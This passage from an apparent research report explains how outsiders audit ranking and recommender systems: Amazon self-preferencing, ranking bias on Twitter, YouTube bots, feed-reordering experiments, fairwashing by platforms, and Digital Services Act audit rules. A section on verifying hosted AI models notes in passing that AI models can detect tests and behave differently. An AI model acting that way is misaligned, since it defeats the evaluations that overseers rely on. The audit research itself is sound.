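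The team could also see the scores, and confirmed that men did better than women with the same score. That is good evidence that the test works, but the conditions were favourable. InstaJobs didn't show anyone a ranked list, so there were no position effects to correct, and LinkedIn supplied the outcomes. Outsiders can rarely get outcome data. Harpenau and colleagues found that researchers studying whether platforms favour their own products often had to estimate sales, or get the figures from sellers and data companies.

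### Comparing items that look equally good

An auditor without outcome data can check whether items with similar visible qualities get similar positions. In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) did this for Amazon, which sells its own brands alongside those of other companies.

Each week from late June 2023 to March 2024, he collected the first three pages of results for 100 common searches, such as "AA batteries" and "yoga mat", on 22 national Amazon sites. This gave about 8.2 million usable listings. The median position was 31 for Amazon's own products and 76 for the rest. Some of that gap could reflect better or cheaper products, so Waldfogel used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others fixed:

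position = effects of visible qualities + *α* × (1 if the product is Amazon's own, otherwise 0) + an adjustment for the particular search + error

The visible qualities were price, average star rating, number of ratings, eligibility for Amazon Prime delivery, and whether the listing was an advertisement. Position 1 is the best, so a negative *α* means Amazon's products rank higher than their visible qualities would predict. Over the whole period, their advantage was about 24 positions.

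Amazon's advantage stayed at about 30 positions until the end of October 2023, then suddenly fell to about 20 and remained there. On 6 September, the European Commission had named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law separate from the DSA. The DMA bans gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies, and Amazon had until March 2024 to comply. The other large brands that Waldfogel tracked showed no such change.

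The figure of 30 measures favouritism only if the regression includes everything that should affect a product's position. Amazon's products might be better in ways the data don't show, such as having fewer returns. Waldfogel therefore calls *α* a "rank differential" rather than bias. He also estimated this differential for 142 other brands. Amazon's was the largest before the designation and still at the 98th percentile afterwards. That is suspicious, but some brand has to be the most appealing, and it could be Amazon's.

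The sudden fall is stronger evidence, because it depends only on the weaker assumption that hidden quality changes slowly. Products don't usually become much less appealing in a week, so Amazon probably changed how it ranked them. In March 2024, Amazon reported that its ranking was unbiased. Waldfogel points out that if that was true by then, the more favourable treatment before the designation must have been self-preferencing.

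It's harder to say what caused the change. The advantage fell by almost the same amount outside the EU (the difference was 0.7 positions, well within the margin of error), so Amazon may have made one worldwide change because of the DMA. But it may also have been responding to the US Federal Trade Commission, which sued it in the same month as the designation, alleging among other things that it biased search results towards its own products. The rankings alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

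Most of the fall in the advantage of Amazon's own products came from a change in which products appeared. For the same product in the same search, the advantage shrank by only about two positions, while the share of listings that were Amazon's own fell by about a third. Because the data cover only the first three pages of results, an auditor can't tell a product that Amazon demoted to page four from one that it stopped selling. The auditor would want to rule out a change in Amazon's product range before attributing the whole fall to the ranking.

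Harpenau and colleagues report a technical objection to this kind of regression. Ranking systems usually score each item and then sort by score, so treating positions as scores can distort both the estimate and its margin of error. They think a design by Chen and Tsai (2024) comes closer to showing cause and effect. Chen and Tsai look at moments when Amazon runs out of a product that another seller still has, and check whether the product then gets fewer recommendations. Because the product is the same, its hidden qualities matter much less. Chen and Tsai still have to assume that Amazon didn't run out because of a change in demand that also affects recommendations.

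### Bias in the pool and bias in the order

Search results can also lean one way because most of the available material does. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) separated this "input bias" from the bias that the ranking adds, using political searches on Twitter (now X).

They gave each tweet a score from −1 for Republican-leaning to +1 for Democratic-leaning. Input bias is the average score of all the tweets that match a search, which is what a user would see on average if Twitter picked matching tweets at random. Output bias is calculated from the ranked results and gives more weight to those near the top. The auditor takes the average score of the first result, then of the first two, then of the first three, and so on, and averages these averages. With five results, the first counts for 46% of the total and the last for 4%. Ranking bias is the difference:

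ranking bias = output bias − input bias

Suppose the matching tweets are evenly split, so the input bias is 0, and a search returns two Democratic-leaning tweets followed by two Republican-leaning ones. The running averages are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0, and their mean, 0.58, is the output bias. All of this bias comes from the ranking, even though the four results are evenly split.

The researchers ran 25 searches in a week of December 2015 that included one Republican and one Democratic presidential debate. Every ten minutes, they saved the top 20 results for each search. For the input, they used Twitter's streaming interface to collect more than 8.2 million tweets that contained the search terms. Some of the results were:

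| Search | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.31 |

Most of the strong Democratic lean in results about Sanders was already in the pool being ranked, but an auditor who saw only the output might attribute it to the ranking. For Jeb Bush, the ranking turned a slightly Democratic pool into Republican-leaning results. It also shifted the results of two searches for the same debate in opposite directions.

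On average, the ranking moved results towards the party of the candidate being searched for. Much of this shift seems to come from ranking popular tweets higher. For Jeb Bush, the ranking bias was −0.46 when the researchers sorted tweets only by retweets and −0.34 when they sorted only by likes, both close to the −0.40 for Twitter's own ranking. Twitter's ranking may therefore have reflected its users' preferences and not any political aim of the company.

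The scores are limited because they measure the leaning of each tweet's author, which the researchers inferred from the accounts the author followed. The inferred leaning matched the tweet's own leaning about 75% of the time or more for strongly partisan tweets, but hardly at all for mild ones. A Democratic-leaning result about Trump was often an attack on him, so his score of 0.29 is better read as a sign of hostile coverage than of support for Democrats.

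The method also requires the auditor to see the pool. That was possible for Twitter searches in 2015, but it's much harder for a personalised feed such as X's "For You" timeline, because outsiders see only the candidate posts that reach the screen. And if the auditor counts the candidate posts as the input, any bias in how X chose them will look like bias in the available material.

### Bots that copy a real user and then stop

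Users' choices and a platform's recommendations affect each other. If someone's YouTube history fills with far-right videos, YouTube may have recommended them, or the person may have sought them out. Panel studies of real users record what people watched but usually not what YouTube offered them. Bots that automatically click on recommendations show what YouTube offers, but not what a similar person would have watched without the recommendations.

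Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and selected 125, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would form the same picture of all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always chose the top video in the sidebar, the third chose at random from the sidebar, and the fourth chose at random from the homepage. The researchers defined the user's own contribution as

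preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what a recommendation-following bot watched

A positive result means the real person's choices were more partisan than YouTube's recommendations. The result was positive for all three rules. The gap was small for centrist users and grew with the amount of far-right material in a person's history. On average, the recommendations had a moderating influence.

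The team also tested how quickly YouTube reacts when a user's interests change. Bots watched videos from far-right viewing histories, then switched to videos from the histories of centrist users. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar, however long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

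This is a much better comparison than watching bots alone, but the "preference" it measures already includes some of YouTube's influence, because the real people chose their videos while YouTube was recommending things to them. If recommendations had gradually given someone a taste for far-right videos over several years, that taste would be counted as the person's own preference. The design shows what happens when an established viewer starts to follow recommendations, but not how that person became such a viewer.

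The bots also compressed months of normal viewing into two or three days. The experiment took place in early 2023, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content. Earlier claims that YouTube radicalised people may have been right about the old system, which nobody can now rebuild to check.

### Browser extensions that reorder real feeds

To measure how a feed affects people's opinions, researchers need human volunteers rather than bots, and a way to change what the volunteers see. A browser extension can do this without the platform's agreement. It intercepts the feed before it appears on the screen, sends the posts to the researchers' server, and displays them in a new order.

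Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In another, with 529 people, it added more flagged posts. After three days without changes and seven with them, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

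People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. However, the 95% confidence intervals were wide and only just excluded zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first). The two experiments changed exposure in opposite directions and got opposite results, which supports the finding. *Science* published the work in 2025.

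In a later and much larger test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Two of the rankings promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Of the other three, one added posts that challenged political stereotypes, one added posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and one added news from 95 selected sources.

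Together, the five rankings reduced an index of political hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Even the ranking that added news had no significant effect on how much people knew about the news.

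Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance, and the effect on hostility was significant at the 5% level. Ten independent tests with no real effects would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one such result, so this wouldn't be convincing alone. The effect is more believable because the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar, though only two of the rankings had a significant effect individually.

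These experiments compare the platform's ranking with a replacement, so they show that a different order would change people's feelings a little, but not how the platform's algorithm compares with having none. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on that question, which assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks.

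*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to think the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable. Their party loyalty didn't detectably change. Moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect.

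Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. It led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers temporarily replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. Given this explanation, the algorithm could still have influenced those users when they first joined.

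Extensions can also test a marketplace. Harpenau and colleagues describe an experiment by Farronato and others (2025) that hid Amazon's own brands from one group of shoppers. A second group lost the same number of randomly chosen products, to check whether shoppers were just reacting to having less choice, and a third saw everything. Hiding products moved the remaining ones up the page by chance, which helped the researchers separate the advantage of a high position from a product's appeal that they could not observe. This is one way for outsiders to estimate the position effect that an outcome test needs.

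### What outputs can and cannot establish

Recorded results are enough to establish exposure, meaning what the sampled accounts or users saw. Establishing a disparity also requires reliable labels for the groups being compared. Showing that a system responds to an input requires matched accounts like those in the TikTok audits. All three findings depend on the platform treating auditors like other users.

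An auditor cannot infer intent from ranked results alone. A ranking that favours the company's own products could come from a deliberate rule, a model trained on past sales, or a popularity score that nobody checked for side effects. With the SABRE reservation system, the evidence of intent came from the airline president's testimony to Congress.

Auditors can identify the feature that determines a ranking only in simple cases. In *Uncovering Influence Cookbooks*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2016) considered services such as Klout, which ranked social media users by influence using a secret formula. They designed a network of five fake profiles that five standard measures of influence would each rank in a different order. If the service uses exactly one of those measures, the order of the profiles reveals which one.

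To estimate the relative weights in a formula that combines several measures, an auditor starts with identical profiles and gives each a different kind of activity, such as gaining new connections. The auditor repeats the weaker activities until the profiles rank about equally. Each near-tie gives an equation, and the auditor solves the equations together to get the weights. This works only if the formula is a weighted sum and the auditor has guessed every important measure. Even then, the auditor can't prove that a measure is absent, because one with a thousandth of another's weight would have no visible effect. The machine-learning models behind a modern feed are far more complicated than a weighted sum.

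Even researchers who control the ranking may not isolate the effect of each feature. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) used controlled experiments to compare a neutral ranking with one that both rewarded engagement and personalised the results. The combination increased polarisation, but because the comparison changed both features at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

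Results from one group of people may not hold for others. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used only desktop viewing histories, and both feed-reordering experiments ran only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media on their phones. In the six-month experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 62% of them leaned Democratic. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians, journalists and other creators would also adapt their posts, which could have effects that no sample of volunteers would reveal. Stray and colleagues expect these adaptations to increase the benefits, but their experiment couldn't test that.

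## Can a company show auditors something other than what users get?

An outsider can draw reliable conclusions from ranked results only if the platform treats the auditor like any other user. A company can deliberately break that assumption, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution while the test lasted. Le Merrer and colleagues cite that scandal as a warning to algorithm auditors, because a company could give the auditor an acceptable version of its system and run another for everyone else. Researchers call this "fairwashing" when the aim is to make an unfair system look fair.

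### One system or two

An auditor who queries a system learns what it returns to the auditor, but not whether a user would have received the same answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) therefore uses one function for the answers the auditor gets and another for the answers users get. The auditor has to decide whether the first function is fair and whether it matches the second. The auditor can judge fairness, at least approximately, from queries, but needs information from another source to check whether the two functions match.

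Even if a company shows auditors exactly what users get, a finite set of answers can't rule out violations. Suppose an auditor tries 300 random searches on a site that claims to sort flights by price, and finds no violation. If 1% of searches broke the rule, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. On a site with ten million searches a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100,000 bad results a day. If the site treats the auditor differently from users, the calculation gives no information about the rate for users.

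### Why flexible models are harder to audit

A company could also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assume that the company must keep giving the same answers to the auditor's original questions, since the auditor could ask them again, and work out how much the model's other answers could change.

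Take 1,000 loan applicants, half of them men and half women, and an auditor who checks 50 of each. The auditor measures the gap between the two acceptance rates, which can be anything from −100 percentage points (the bank accepts only women) to +100 (it accepts only men). If the bank's model is flexible enough to produce any combination of answers, the 100 audited answers reveal nothing about the other 900 applicants. The bank could later accept all the remaining men and reject all the remaining women, or the reverse. With the gap written as a fraction, the range still open is

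2 − (share of men audited + share of women audited) = 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8

or 180 of the original 200 points. Only the number of people audited in each group matters, so no clever way of choosing them beats choosing at random. A simpler model has less freedom. If it just adds up income and debts with fixed weights, each answer limits what it can do with many other applicants.

Godinot and colleagues tested how much a company could change a model after an audit, using public datasets on income, school exams and reoffending and auditing 10% of each. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for later changes. The most flexible models, built from decision trees, allowed almost the full range of changes on the income and exam data. The researchers conclude that auditors can do no better than random sampling with the large models now in use, but they tested only yes-or-no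 decisions on small tables of data, not feeds or language models.

This is a worst case. A bank that rejected every woman not included in its audit would soon attract complaints, whatever the audit had found. But ordinary updates can also make an audit out of date, even if the company has no bad intentions. This is one reason findings about TikTok's feed may not last, as Mosnar and colleagues warned.

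### Differences that nobody intended

Platforms often test changes on a small share of users. If a platform is testing a new ranking on 5% of accounts, an auditor with forty accounts will have two in the test on average, and has about a 13% chance of having none. The auditor may mistake the different results on those two accounts for special treatment, even though the platform picked them at random.

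Official interfaces and shared datasets also differ from the product for mundane reasons. The gaps in TikTok's and Instagram's research interfaces are one example. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that Social Science One, a project through which Meta shared data with academics, suffered a major setback when researchers found inconsistencies in the data.

A mismatch between what auditors and users see is weak evidence of deceit, since a bug or a delay in updating could also cause one. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, argue that where an official interface should match the website exactly, any discrepancy would "immediately signal an intentional manipulation". That seems too strong. A difference that appears only for known auditors, or only for the questions they ask, is much more suspicious. Even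 then, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests can't reveal what the developers intended.

### TikTok's false explanations and Meta's deleted advertisements

TikTok offers users explanations of why it recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, collected these explanations with sock-puppet accounts and compared them with what the accounts had done. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything. Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", always appeared.

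The researchers could spot the false explanations because they knew the account's full history. Their finding doesn't show that TikTok treated auditors differently from ordinary users, who may well have seen the same false reasons. It also doesn't show whether TikTok's ranking counted comments the account had never made or the explanations were unrelated to the ranking.

An auditor can't rely on a platform's description of its system. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, warn of "circular validation", in which statutory auditors assess a platform's compliance using inaccurate information from the platform itself. Auditors can avoid this by testing how the system behaves. Le Merrer and colleagues describe a test in which the auditor submits two profiles that are identical except for race. If the decisions differ, an explanation that leaves out race can't be complete.

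A case from Japan looks far more deliberate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public database that regulators can search for fraudulent advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements that turned up. It did this instead of screening advertisements systematically, which would have cost more.

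Users and regulators could see the same database, and the deleted advertisements were really gone. Meta didn't need to maintain a second version for regulators, because their searches were no longer a fair sample of what was on the platform. Regulators could therefore learn little from clean results about the scams they hadn't searched for.

### The Facebook feed during the 2020 election

The best-known dispute about a changing system is about a study that Meta took part in. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, academics working with Meta gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess and colleagues, reported that the chronological feed showed people more political content and more untrustworthy content. On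 Facebook, the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower.

But Meta changed the "normal" algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit misinformation about voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi's team estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. The algorithm may therefore have seemed to filter out misinformation better than it usually did.

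If the 24% drop had applied throughout the experiment, then without it the algorithmic feed would have contained roughly 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The measures probably affected only the last seven of the 13 weeks, which would make the correction smaller, but a surge of misinformation after the election may have hidden part of their effect, which would make it larger. The estimate is also rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. In ordinary times, Facebook's algorithmic feed probably still contains less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but 41% is a doubtful estimate of the difference.

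Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reported that Meta funded the study and provided 12 of its co-authors but had no right to approve it before publication. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) responded to a later, broader critique of the Meta collaboration in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They rejected the charge that academics had let industry partners control how they coded variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings harder to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

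The two sides may both be partly right, because the academics could have had full control of their analysis without having any control over the feed. Meta said it took the measures because of the election, and this evidence doesn't show that it wanted to influence the research. Bagchi and colleagues claim only that a company could improve its image this way if it knew researchers were watching. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

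The same problem affects newer results. In 2026 the collaboration published an experiment that removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months, and found no effect on their beliefs or attitudes. In the commentary *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney notes that the emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy content in the control group's feed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of removing some more of it. It also removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

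### Checking which AI model is answering

People who use an AI model over the internet usually have to trust the provider about which model they are using. A company that hosts someone else's model might save money by running a compressed version, and a developer might update a model without changing its name. A developer's chatbot may add instructions and filters that the programming interface lacks, so results from tests through that interface may not apply to the product that the public uses.

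If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run a trusted copy and send the same prompts to it and to the company's service. A single different answer means little, because a language model's output is usually partly random. The auditor has to collect many answers to each prompt and check whether the service's answers differ from the copy's by more than the copy's answers differ from one run to the next. Auditors of TikTok run pairs of identical accounts for the same reason, to measure random variation.

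When a company keeps its model's weights secret, auditors may have no trusted copy to compare with. They can still compare today's answers with last month's, or the chatbot's answers with the API's, and detect a difference without knowing which models produced them.

Le Merrer and colleagues describe another test, in which a developer builds a "watermark" into a model so that it gives particular answers to a secret set of inputs, called keys. If a remote service gives those answers, it is probably running that model. Developers use this to catch people who copy their models without permission, but an auditor with the keys could use it to check a provider's claims. A match is better evidence of a model's origin than of whether it has been altered, because a modified copy may still give the expected answers. Confirming the model's identity also does not show how it behaves with users, since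 AI models can sometimes detect a test and act differently.

### How auditors can detect a difference

An auditor's most direct defence is a second source of evidence that the company doesn't control. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor with only one official interface can't detect manipulation that makes the answers look fair. They then simulate an auditor who also uses the public website.

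In the simulation, a model that predicts high incomes selected women at 24% of the rate for men, below the 80% that the auditor required. The official interface gave altered answers that met the standard. The auditor used 127 of its 750 allowed queries to compare the interface with the website, and detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The website didn't state anyone's gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names, which was right in 94.2% of cases. Wrong guesses produce some mismatches even if the company is honest, so the auditor has to know how many to expect. That estimate must come from an independent source, because a company that supplied it could make manipulation look like ordinary error.

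An auditor can compare what a social media company shows them with what appears on undeclared accounts, which the company doesn't know belong to an auditor. These accounts work only until the platform detects and bans them. Data donated by users avoids this problem because it comes from real accounts. Feeds are personalized, so the auditor should compare overall shares, such as the proportion of political posts, and look for gaps larger than those between similar donors.

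Independent records also help with experiments. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that real-world tests of platform features generally need the company's collaboration, which it rarely gives. Tests run through browser extensions are an exception. If researchers also use the extensions to record what the control group sees each day, they can notice a sudden change like the one in November 2020, even if the company doesn't announce it.

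Auditors can also use prior knowledge to detect manipulation. An auditor of a moderation system, for example, might collect posts that clearly ought to stay online and check whether the system leaves them up. A company that alters its answers to look fair will tend to get more of these cases wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) prove that the auditor must keep the collection private, because a company that knew the expected answers could always produce ones that looked both fair and honest.

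Keeping the auditor's examples private isn't always enough. In simulations, companies could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to recognise whether someone in a photo was smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank to nothing as the auditor's collection grew towards 5,000 examples. For harder tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job, companies could still hide some of the gap. Models make many mistakes on hard tasks even when nobody has altered their answers, so altered answers don't stand out. Feeds are probably harder still to audit this way, because people don't agree on the right order.

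Auditors can also hide from the company which answers they will use, since checking a few known answers can miss small alterations. Suppose an audit covers 400 people, 200 from each of two groups. Altering two answers is enough to change the measured gap between the groups by one percentage point. If the auditor already knows the true answers for five of the 400, the chance that at least one altered answer is among those five is about 1 − (1 − 2/400)⁵, or 2.5%. In the 2026 proposal by Godinot and colleagues, the company first commits to answers for a much larger set of people. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random 400, using a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which ones.

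To be confident of passing, a dishonest company would have to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which would make it more likely to falsify a case the auditor knows. In the researchers' experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The method only works if the company takes part, so it suits a regulator better than an outside researcher.

Logs can help auditors distinguish deception from routine changes. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms the way scientists register experiments in advance, and they call for consistent disclosure. With a dated record of updates and tests, an auditor could check whether an odd result came from an experiment on 5% of users. Logs of what the platform actually showed people would be even more useful, because an auditor with inside access could pick real sessions at random and compare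 them with the audit results. Because the company writes these logs itself, the auditor should check some of them against data donated by users.

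## What does the Digital Services Act require of platforms and their auditors?

The DSA gives the statutory auditor a right to see a company's logs and source code, which outside researchers can rarely get. Each year, a very large service assesses the risks it creates, takes measures against them, pays for an audit, responds to the auditor's recommendations and publishes the results. Vetted researchers and the European Commission can obtain inside information too, under separate rules.

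### Assessing and reducing risks

The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company that it has designated the company's service as very large. By then the company must have carried out its first risk assessment under Article 34. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks.

The assessment has to cover four groups of systemic risk:

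- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

For each risk, the company must consider how its ranking systems, moderation, advertising, terms of service and use of data affect that risk. It must also consider whether people manipulate the service, for example with fake accounts, and whether the risk differs between countries or languages. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

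Article 34 sets no unit of measurement or threshold for any of these risks. The company must consider how severe and probable each one is, but the article doesn't require it to estimate, for example, what share of the videos in teenagers' feeds are harmful.

Article 35 then requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It lists eleven kinds, including changes to the design of the service, age checks, faster removal of illegal content, and "testing and adapting" ranking systems, and lets the company choose among them. A company that found its feed led teenagers from dieting videos to videos about self-harm could change the ranking, check users' ages, or give parents more control, as long as the measures worked and didn't restrict people's rights too much.

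### Choosing and paying the auditor

The audit under Article 37 covers far more than ranking. The auditor must assess whether the company has met every duty in the DSA's third chapter, from handling complaints to labelling advertisements, and kept any commitments it has made under the EU's codes of conduct.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, and under Article 37, regulators have no say in the choice. Before signing a contract, the company must check that the auditor is independent and competent. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. The same firm can't audit a company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee must not depend on the audit's result.

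The European Commission's audit rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, apply these limits to every auditing firm and subcontractor. They therefore exclude a firm that the company recently hired to test its moderation system, but not the firm that audits its financial accounts. Members of an audit team need the required expertise only as a group, and under the regulation's recitals, scientific publications can count as evidence of it. An accountancy firm could therefore hire a university group that runs sock-puppet audits.

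These rules still leave a conflict of interest. The company can decide each year whether to rehire its auditor, so an auditor that gives harsh opinions risks losing years of fees. The DSA is stricter after the Commission has found a company in breach of its duties as a very large service. The company must then draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit and names the auditor and the method, and the Commission can reject the plan.

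### Access and opinions

Before the audit starts, the company must describe its internal controls, the processes and checks it uses to make sure it complies with the Act. It must also explain its algorithms and how they interact. The auditor's right of access extends to contractors, such as outsourced moderation firms. The company may not influence which methods the auditor uses.

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty. "Positive" means that the company complied. "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on how the company measures its own compliance. "Negative" means that it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative.

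Sometimes the auditor can't reach a conclusion, perhaps because evidence is missing. It must then explain why. Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion.

### The company's response and publication

If the audit opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to set out its plans in an internal "audit implementation report", which goes to the regulators. It can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe what it has done instead to address any breach. The next year's auditor checks whether the company followed the audit rules.

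Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the measures it took, the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit report. It must send them to the Commission and its national regulator as soon as they are complete.

The public may not see a company's first risk assessment until it is 15 months old. If the Commission notifies a company on 1 January 2027, the company's duties begin on 1 May, and its first risk assessment is due by then. The auditor has until about 1 May 2028 to finish the first report, and the company has until August 2028 to publish everything. The repeated audits of TikTok suggest that a feed can change considerably over a few years, so the assessment may already be partly out of date when it is published.

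The company can also remove confidential information and anything that would weaken security or harm users from the published versions. The regulators receive the complete text and the reasons for each removal. Members of the public have tried to get the missing parts from the Commission. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release X's risk assessment report, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Commission had presumed that the whole report was confidential, but Anjinho said it should have assessed the report individually.

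### Two duties specific to ranking

Article 27 applies to online platforms generally, including many that are not very large. A platform must state the "main parameters" of its ranking systems in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but the article doesn't mention numerical weights. A video platform could say that watching a video to the end counts for more than liking it, without saying how much more. If users can choose between rankings, the control must be easy to reach from the part of the page that the ranking affects.

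Article 38 also requires very large services to offer, for each of their ranking systems, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* gives chronological order as an example of an alternative. A service can still make the profiled feed the default.

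Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to free it from obligations that included offering an option without profiling (*Amazon EU Sarl*, 2025, on the EU courts' website CURIA). The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

### How certain the auditor has to be

An auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", which the audit regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance, without setting a percentage. The regulation also requires the auditor to analyse the risk of reaching the wrong conclusion about each duty. This "audit risk" has three components, which come from financial auditing.

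| Component | Meaning | Example for a feed without profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The nature of the service or the duty makes a breach likely | Dozens of programs build the feed, and most of them normally use personal data |
| Control risk | The company's own checks fail to prevent or correct an error in time | Nobody checks the option again after a software update |
| Detection risk | The auditor fails to notice a relevant error | The auditor tests the website, but the error affects only the phone app |

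Financial auditors often multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The regulation doesn't prescribe this formula, but it shows how the components depend on each other. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that personal data would affect the feed if the company did no checking, and a 50% chance that the company's checks would miss it. To keep the audit risk at 5%, the detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5), or 25%, so the auditor must be able to find at least three out of four such errors. If the company's checks caught nothing, the limit would fall to 12.5%, and the auditor would have to find at least seven out of eight. The limit depends on the auditor's judgement because the 40% and 50% are guesses.

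The auditor also has to set a "materiality threshold" for each duty. This is the point beyond which errors, alone or combined, would reasonably affect the conclusion. It can be a number or a description. One misplaced post in a million would probably fall below the threshold, while an error that affected every user in Malta would probably exceed it.

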